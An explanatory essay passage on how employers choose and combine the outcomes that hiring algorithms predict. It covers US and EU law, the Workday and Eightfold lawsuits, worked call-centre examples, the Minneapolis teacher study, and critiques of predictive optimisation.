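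Title VII also limits how an employer can repair a biased model. Since 1991, it has banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. If group B in the earlier example were a racial group, a US employer would probably break the law by adding 0.3 to the group's predictions to cancel the error in the labels. The law is less settled on whether an employer may correct or replace the label before training.

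Employers also face less legal risk if they compare targets while designing the algorithm. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing them broken down by race. But the Court accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity.

### Criterion measures in the Uniform Guidelines

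Four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describes them as the government's main guidance on validating selection methods. The guidelines require validation only when a method has adverse impact, so a vendor that keeps its impact ratios above 0.8 may never have to defend its target. Pymetrics might have to defend the targets of its models that fell below 0.8 in particular positions.

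When an employer validates a method against a criterion, the Guidelines require the criterion to represent important work behaviour or outcomes. They do not treat all targets alike:

| Target | Position under the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Production rate, errors, lateness, absence or length of service | Acceptable without a full job analysis if the employer can show that it matters in the job |
| Rating of overall performance | Acceptable if a study of the job shows that it is appropriate |
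| Success in training | Acceptable if the employer measures it properly and shows that the training is relevant |
| Interview result, or likeness to current staff | Absent from the list, and neither is work behaviour or an outcome of work |

Under the Guidelines, employers should develop rating methods and instructions carefully, because supervisors' judgements may be biased. They should also examine every criterion, including apparently objective ones, for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores. This matters most when groups differ significantly on the criterion, as Black and white employees did on the "top performer" label.

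The Supreme Court had already rejected a poor set of ratings in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill had checked its tests against supervisors' opinions of which of two employees did the better job, a standard the Court called "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". But a year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court accepted a police test that predicted results in recruit training (an immediate criterion, in Thorndike's terms), without proof that the test predicted performance as an officer.

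Under the Guidelines, a correlation should generally be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With records on 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would meet that standard but would be almost useless for choosing between two applicants. The Guidelines therefore call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the method has a large adverse impact. The same applies when an employer relies on a single method related to only one of many aspects of the job. This could include a model trained only on tenure or sales.

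### Is an accurate prediction a sufficient defence?

Barocas and Selbst concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that Title VII would probably permit a model that predicts a legitimate job outcome, even if the correlations it uses reflect past prejudice. Kim thinks this makes the employer's defence too easy. A training procedure selects features because they correlate with the target, so an employer that points to the correlation has only shown that the procedure worked. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, she argues that the employer should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that no problem in the data or the model's construction is biasing the results.

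The CV model that favoured people named Jared who had played lacrosse is an example of what worries her. The pattern may have been real in that company's records, but nobody could explain how a first name makes someone better at a job. The pattern more likely reflects who had received opportunities there.

Those who would accept statistical validation can reply that explanations are often less reliable than evidence. Evolv found that previous call-centre experience made no difference at Xerox, even though requiring it sounds reasonable. If courts rejected every correlation that nobody could explain, employers might return to plausible rules that don't work. The Guidelines are closer to this view, since they don't require a criterion-related study to explain why a score predicts the criterion.

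The disagreement matters more for the target than for features. An employer can test an odd feature on new data and discard it if the pattern disappears, but the same test cannot expose label bias. Even someone who accepts unexplained features therefore has reason to support Kim's demand for evidence about the data.

### Federal agencies withdraw

An executive order of 23 April 2025 turned federal agencies away from disparate-impact enforcement. Mondaq reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations and issue letters letting complainants sue on their own. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI from its website. Kim told TechTarget, in *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*, that such guidance had only explained how existing law would apply.

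In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII to the extent that they allow liability for disparate effects alone. Under the opinion, common methods such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related, and plaintiffs would have to prove causation and identify an equally effective alternative. National Law Review notes that this is the executive branch's position, not a court decision. Two other agencies have since removed the Guidelines from their regulations.

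On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version. It scheduled the rule to be published in November and to take effect in January 2027, but the rule does not seem to have been published by late November. Until it takes effect, the EEOC's version remains in place for private employers.

Title VII does not change, so applicants can still sue. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns that employers would remain liable for disparate impact but lose the protection of following an official validation standard. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep validation records and data on applicants' race and sex. Without those records, a rejected applicant would find it harder to show adverse impact, and a court might never consider what the model predicts.

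### New York City audits the selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited for bias within the year before using them, and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to check what the tool predicts or how well. An employer could therefore publish the same results for a tool trained to predict sales as for one trained to predict a prejudiced manager's ratings.

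For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can understate the effect on hiring. With group B's mistaken labels, the audit ratio would be 0.79, but the ratio among people hired would be 0.59 if an employer selected the top 10 per cent.

Employers must also tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. An employer might satisfy this requirement by listing "communication skills", without revealing that the tool was trained to predict recruiters' yes-or-no decisions.

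Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

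State laws are also changing. Colorado repealed its broad AI act in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with narrower requirements, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

### The EU asks what a system optimises

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the target. It classes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties on these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

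The provider will have to state in its technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for and give the reasons for the main design choices. The Act's rules on training data also require providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and to examine the data for possible biases. A provider that uses review scores as labels would therefore have to record that it assumes they measure good work.

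The Act requires providers to document this, but doesn't ensure that what they write is true. It doesn't list acceptable targets, and providers of hiring systems will generally assess their own compliance. The technical documentation is for regulators, so applicants won't automatically see it. But an authority that investigates a system should at least be able to find out what it predicts.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include candidates during recruitment, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that infers enthusiasm from a written transcript. Such software would still be high-risk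 if an employer used it to evaluate candidates.

A system that links facial movements directly to sales, without identifying an emotion, is harder to classify. The Act distinguishes between detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, and using it to infer how someone feels. A vendor might argue that its model only detects expressions. If that argument succeeded, the high-risk duties would still apply, including the duty to explain the model's target.

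### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US lawsuit concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. Three other named plaintiffs have joined him in alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, but no court has decided whether it happened. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

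Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue in the case. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The plaintiffs say these tools rely on historical hiring data, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If that data includes recruiters' decisions as labels, the target may be "shortlisted" or "was hired before". If a tool only compares skills with a job posting, the posting is in effect the target. Public accounts of the case do not establish which target each tool uses.

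The plaintiffs' expert found that rejection rates for Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected rates. This makes chance an implausible explanation but doesn't show how large the gap is. With a million applicants in each of two groups, pass rates of 20 and 19 per cent would differ by about 18 standard deviations, with an impact ratio of 0.95. With 10,000 in each group, the same number of standard deviations would require pass rates of about 20 and 11 per cent, a ratio of 0.54.

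Workday denies the claims and says its tools use only job qualifications. This describes the tools' inputs but not the labels they were trained to predict. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the plaintiffs represent what could be millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It argues that two companies built the three features, that they used different training data, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

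Workday also points out that plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

If the case reaches the question of job-relatedness, Workday may have to state what each tool predicts and produce any studies that compare its scores with job performance, though such studies may not exist. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court has refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data and has distinguished what Workday's AI does from screening criteria that employers chose. Employers probably hold most of the records of how hires turned out, so the case could reveal what a tool predicts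 without showing whether that was a good target.

### What does "likelihood of success" mean?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two rejected applicants, sued the software vendor Eightfold in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold uses résumés, employers' data and online sources to score applicants from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. Their case is based on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 rather than discrimination law. They argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Act, which would give applicants the right to see and dispute them.

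Eightfold contests much of this. The TechTarget opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company that supplies software to employers differs from an agency that compiles and sells files on people. Eightfold's motion to dismiss the case had been ready for a decision since July, but the court had not ruled on it by early October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

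The complaint does not define success, which could mean performing well, staying in the job, or getting hired. A score of 4 would mean something different in each case. An applicant could dispute a wrong date in her work history without knowing what the score is meant to predict, but she would need to know that to dispute the score itself.

Even if the plaintiffs win, she might not find out. The Act allows reporting agencies to leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the files they disclose to consumers. An employer would have to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, but the copy might show only her score.

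## How can an employer choose among targets or combine them?

Suppose Maria's call centre has one vacancy and has trained three models. They predict how many months an applicant would stay, what rating a manager would give her, and how much she would sell. Four people are in the running:

| Applicant | Months in the job | Manager's rating (1 to 5) | Sales (average agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
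| Ana | 30 | 3.1 | 90 |
| Ben | 14 | 4.4 | 110 |
| Chen | 20 | 3.6 | 140 |
| Dara | 26 | 4.0 | 112 |

The company would hire Ana if its target were tenure, Ben if it were ratings and Chen if it were sales. Dara comes second on all three, so the company would not hire her if it used any one of these targets alone.

### Weighing one prediction against another

The company could combine the predictions into one score. If it added the raw numbers, the score would depend almost entirely on sales, because the applicants' sales differ by up to 50 points and their ratings by little more than 1. The usual remedy is to standardise each prediction by subtracting the average for the four applicants and dividing by their standard deviation. For months, the average is 22.5 and the standard deviation is 7, so Ana's 30 months becomes (30 − 22.5)/7, or 1.07.

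| Applicant | Months | Rating | Sales | Average, equal weights | Average, sales counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.07 | −1.21 | −1.12 | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Ben | −1.21 | 1.12 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Chen | −0.36 | −0.31 | 1.31 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Dara | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Dara gets the job if the company weights the three predictions equally, but Chen overtakes her once sales count about 16 per cent more than each of the other two. Nothing in the company's records shows that equal weights are better than slightly unequal ones. The weights are a value judgement about what the company wants from its agents, like the police department's choice between arrests and rapport.

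The company can narrow the judgement by putting a dollar value on the outcomes that have one. Suppose each sales point is worth $10 a month after wages, and replacing an agent costs $5,000. Chen is then worth $1,400 − $5,000/20, or $1,150 a month, and Dara $928. But Dara's predicted rating is 0.4 higher, so she is still the better hire if the company judges that the things ratings capture, such as helping colleagues, are worth more than about $560 a month per rating point.

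Standardising within a group of applicants also means that adding a weak applicant can change how the others rank. Suppose a fifth person, Eli, applies, with predictions of 2 months, a rating of 3.8 and sales of 113. He has no chance of getting the job, but his 2 months raise the standard deviation for tenure from 7 to 11 months, so differences in tenure count for less. His average sales figure lowers the standard deviation for sales from about 21 to 18, so differences in sales count for more. With equal weights, Chen now ranks above Dara. The company can avoid this by dividing by a fixed number, such as the standard deviation of the same outcome among its current staff.

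### One composite criterion or several

Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether to combine measures of job success. Bechtoldt (1951) wrote that researchers usually merged them into a composite "measure of success". The practical argument for combining them, given in Texas Wesleyan University's *The Criterion Domain*, is that an employer needs some overall evaluation to decide whether to hire someone.

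Ghiselli (1956), in *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, identified three problems with using a single criterion. Different measures of performance may have different causes, in which case their sum doesn't measure any one thing. Performance also changes over time, so the agent who sells the most in the first month may not sell the most after a year. And two people can be equally good in different ways. If one agent sells a lot and another calms angry customers, they may get the same composite score, which doesn't show a manager who needs one of these skills more than the other which agent has it.

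A builder can train a separate model for each measure and combine the predictions only when choosing a candidate. With ordinary linear regression, this produces the same ranking as combining the labels first, as long as the people, features and weights are the same. But separate models let the company check each label for bias and change the weights without retraining. Each model can also use everyone who has its label, whereas a composite label needs people who have all of them.

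The company could instead set a minimum for each prediction. Requiring at least 18 months, a rating of 3.5 and sales of 100 would rule out Ana and Ben. It would also prevent high sales from making up for a rating below 3.5, which can happen when the predictions are added up. The company would then have to justify the three cut-offs instead of the weights, and it would still have to choose between Chen and Dara.

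Combining measures can make a target easier to predict. *The development of a criterion composite for sales success* (1979) combined eight measures into a score for first-year success and found it more predictable than tenure alone or productivity adjusted for tenure. This may be because luck in one measure partly cancels out luck in another. However, as with recruiters' choices, a target can be easier to predict and still be a worse one to use.

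### The same teachers, selected on two targets

Hiring in the Minneapolis public schools shows how much the target matters. In *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*, Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019) studied 16,071 applications for teaching jobs there from 2007 to 2013. For the applicants who were hired, they linked the application forms to four outcomes: value added to pupils' test scores, ratings by expert observers, evaluations by pupils, and how long the teacher stayed.

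Much of the work went into turning job histories into features. An algorithm used each past job's title and description to match it to a standard occupation. A US government database lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation needs, so Sajjadiani and colleagues could calculate how much each past job's requirements differed from those of teaching. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to recent and longer-held jobs. Another algorithm sorted applicants' reasons for leaving earlier jobs into four categories: moving to a better job, escaping a bad one, losing the job, and everything else.

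The same feature could help an applicant on one target and not on another. Expert observers rated teachers with an advanced degree 0.18 higher, but these teachers' value added was almost the same as other teachers' (−0.02), and their risk of leaving was 10 per cent higher. Past employees of the district were less likely to leave, but their pupils rated them 0.19 lower.

The researchers then compared the teachers whom a model would have recommended with those it would not, using records held back from training. The first three columns are in standard deviations:

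| Model selects on | Value added | Expert observation | Pupils' evaluations | Years in the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value added | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| Predicted retention | +0.14 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +3.53 |

Teachers selected on retention stay about three years longer on average than those selected on value added, but observers and pupils rate them lower than the teachers the district turns down. Selecting on value added improves all four outcomes, so it is attractive if the district can tolerate more turnover than it would have if it selected on retention. Screening in Los Angeles also predicted some outcomes but not others. According to the Fordham Institute's *The effectiveness of Los Angeles's new teacher hiring and screening process*, applicants with higher screening scores went on to have higher value added in English and better evaluations, but the scores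 did not predict who would stay.

The district had outcome data only for teachers it had hired, with retention data for 2,225 and value-added data for 866. To correct for this, Sajjadiani and colleagues first modelled who got hired, using the number and quality of each applicant's competitors. An applicant who faced weak competition may have been hired for reasons unrelated to her teaching, which helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of her work history. The correction assumes that the competition she faced is related to how well she taught only through its effect on hiring.

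The models did not use race, gender or age, and their recommendations were uncorrelated with race and gender. For the 37 per cent of applicants who had not stated their race and gender, the researchers inferred them with another algorithm that was 95 per cent accurate when checked. The results come from one district, and the comparison covers only people who had already passed the district's human screening.

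### Moving the sliders

An employer without such records can still explore the problem with *FairTargetSim*, the simulator mentioned earlier. The user creates two definitions of a good employee by setting five sliders for how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint matter in each. For each definition, the software calculates a weighted average of each person's results from a set of real data on eleven cognitive tests. It then draws 100 "good employees" from the top 15 per cent, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen. It trains a model on each group, using the same technique as pymetrics, and compares the gender, age, education and nationality of the people the two models select.

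The simulator's creators say the differences are often stark. But nobody in the data has a job, and the labels come from the same test scores that the models use as features. The demonstration therefore shows that changing the definition can change who gets selected, but not how large the effect would be with real sales or ratings. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the software draws the 100 people at random. Entering the same settings twice would show how much two models differ by chance alone.

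### Checks before choosing

The first step is a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do and which parts matter. At the call centre, someone would listen to calls and ask agents and team leaders how they spend their time. They might find that agents spend a third of the day with customers who want to cancel, work that the sales figures don't measure. A job analysis takes days of staff time for each kind of job. It also describes the job as people do it now, and agents may exaggerate the importance of what they are good at.

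The company should then collect more than one measure of the parts that matter. *E pluribus unum*, a 2024 commentary, argues for using several methods and raters instead of relying only on supervisors' ratings. For the cancellation calls, the company could count the customers who stay and have someone score a sample of recordings. New measures cost money, and the data take months to accumulate. The measures may also share an error, for example if the manager who writes the ratings also decides who gets the best list of phone numbers.

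A builder who has several labels can train a model on each and score the same past applicants with all of them. The less the resulting shortlists overlap, the more the choice of target matters. The overlap is often smaller than people expect. If two models' scores correlate at 0.8 and the company interviews the top fifth, about 65 of every 100 people on one shortlist will also be on the other. At a correlation of 0.2, about 28 will be. The comparison takes little work once the labels exist, but it can't show which shortlist is better. Shortlists may also overlap because their labels contain the same mistake.

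Next, the company should compare groups on each label before building a model. If women and men sell equally well and stay equally long but women's ratings are lower, the company needs to explain the difference in ratings. The comparison requires data on group membership, which some countries restrict, and a large enough sample. With 50 women and 50 men, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. As with managers' ratings, the comparison alone can't show whether a label is biased. In the United States, it can also help the company find a less discriminatory alternative before a plaintiff does.

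### How wrong would the labels have to be?

Even after these checks, the company won't know how much label bias remains, but it can use sensitivity analysis to find out how much bias would overturn its conclusions. In the method Fawkes and colleagues propose, the analyst treats each recorded label as a possibly wrong copy of the true outcome, draws a diagram of what influences what, and sets a limit on the share of labels that could be wrong. An optimisation program then searches for the lowest and highest true values a fairness measure could have, given the recorded data. She raises the limit and repeats the search until the range becomes too wide to be useful.

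Suppose the call centre tests a model on 100 past hires from each of two groups. In each group, 50 people have a good label, and the model passes 40 of them and nobody else. According to the labels, it finds 80 per cent of the good workers in both groups. If up to 2 per cent of all 200 labels are wrong, the true gap between the groups could be as large as 7 percentage points. If up to 5 per cent are wrong, or ten labels, it could be 20 points. This would happen if, in one group, the model rejected ten people with good labels who were not in fact good workers. It would then have found every good worker in that group and 80 per cent in the other.

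The analyst can narrow the range by making assumptions. If she assumes that managers sometimes underrate people but never overrate them, ten wrong labels can produce a gap of at most 13 points. But a wrong assumption makes the result look safer than it is, so Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible. They also warn that data problems can be worse in combination. When they allowed for 5 per cent of labels being wrong and 5 per cent of people missing from the data, the worst case for one model trained on a widely used dataset was the highest possible level of unfairness.

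The software is free and has a web interface, so using it mainly takes the time of someone who understands it. It works only with outcomes that fall into categories, such as good or not good. More importantly, the company can't tell from the data what share of labels is wrong and has to judge that from other evidence, such as a second set of ratings. The worst case may also be very unlikely.

### Hiring some of the people the model would reject

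An employer can run a trial to get evidence that is unavailable from these calculations. It fills some vacancies at random from applicants who meet the basic requirements but whom the model would reject, then tracks how they do in the job. This is simpler than the exploration bonus, a related method that favours applicants unlike those in the training data.

Suppose the call centre hires 50 people the model rejected, and 25 of them last the year. If they had stayed at the same 60 per cent rate as the people the model recommends, 30 would have lasted. At $5,000 for each replacement, the five additional departures cost the call centre $25,000. It learns fairly little from the trial, because the true rate for the rejected group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. The trial also takes at least a year, and it is unsuitable for jobs in which a bad hire could endanger people.

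The company should track the people in the trial on several measures, including at least one that wasn't the model's target. If it uses only a prejudiced manager's ratings, his prejudice will also distort the trial's results. Managers should not know who is in the trial, because their expectations may affect how they treat and rate those employees.

### Should employers predict at all?

Some researchers think employers should usually not use such a model. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. This definition covers models that predict sales or tenure, but not models that copy recruiters' past decisions, because those predict a judgement instead of a later event. The paper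 doesn't treat such models as legitimate just because they fall outside the definition.

The paper makes seven objections and applies them to eight products, including HireVue's assessments. One is that the target never quite matches what the decision-maker cares about. Social scientists also use proxies, but mostly to study groups, whereas here a mismatch can cost a particular person a job. Another is that choosing the best individuals may not produce the best result overall, since a firm that hires the strongest sellers may end up with people who are rude to customers and don't help each other. The remaining objections are that:

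- the people in the training data differ from those the model will judge;
- nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately;
- technical fixes don't remove the causes of differences between groups;
- a proper appeals process would use up much of the time the software saves;
- people change their behaviour to suit the model, for example by filling a résumé with words from the job advertisement.

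Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the method itself and would reappear in new products. They want developers to prove that a tool is justified before anyone uses it, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer. They call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say it fails "on its own terms", meaning by its developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

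The argument is less conclusive for hiring than for some other uses. The draft rates the evidence on HireVue as only partial or circumstantial for four of the seven objections, including the mismatch between target and goal, partly because companies disclose so little. It also acknowledges that a tool needs less justification when it hands out opportunities and when people can apply elsewhere. The point about applying elsewhere assumes that employers use different criteria, which is less true when many buy models from the same vendor.

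Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery as one alternative. If 80 people meet the call centre's basic requirements and it can interview 20, it draws 20 names at random. The better the model, the more the employer gives up by using a lottery instead. If the model's scores correlate 0.25 with the target, the 20 highest scorers will be about 0.32 standard deviations better on the target, on average, than 20 people chosen at random. If the target correlates only 0.5 with what the company really wants, and the scores are related to that only through the target, the advantage in real quality is about 0.16 standard deviations. An employer might reasonably give up that much for a simple process that gives every qualified applicant the same chance, though it would still have to choose the basic requirements.

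Most employers that stopped using a model would probably go back to relying on managers and recruiters rather than a lottery. Those people also have a target, but it is unwritten and may change from one applicant to the next. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy and biased, and say that people can decide without having to state their goals. Aaron Sojourner, one of the researchers in the Minneapolis study, told Education Week (2019) that current hiring practice was "pretty idiosyncratic, pretty uneven". In the Washington, D.C., public schools, applicants' academic records strongly predicted how well they would teach but were essentially uncorrelated with who got hired, according to a conference abstract from the American Economic Association.

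This is a good reply to anyone who would hand the decision back to managers. It is weaker against a lottery or a published list of requirements, because applicants can see the standard and argue about it. It also doesn't justify any particular model, since one bad target applied to every applicant can do more harm than many managers with different bad habits. But it is a reason to make employers justify human choices too. An employer that can't say what its interviews are supposed to predict would also struggle to answer many of the 27 questions.
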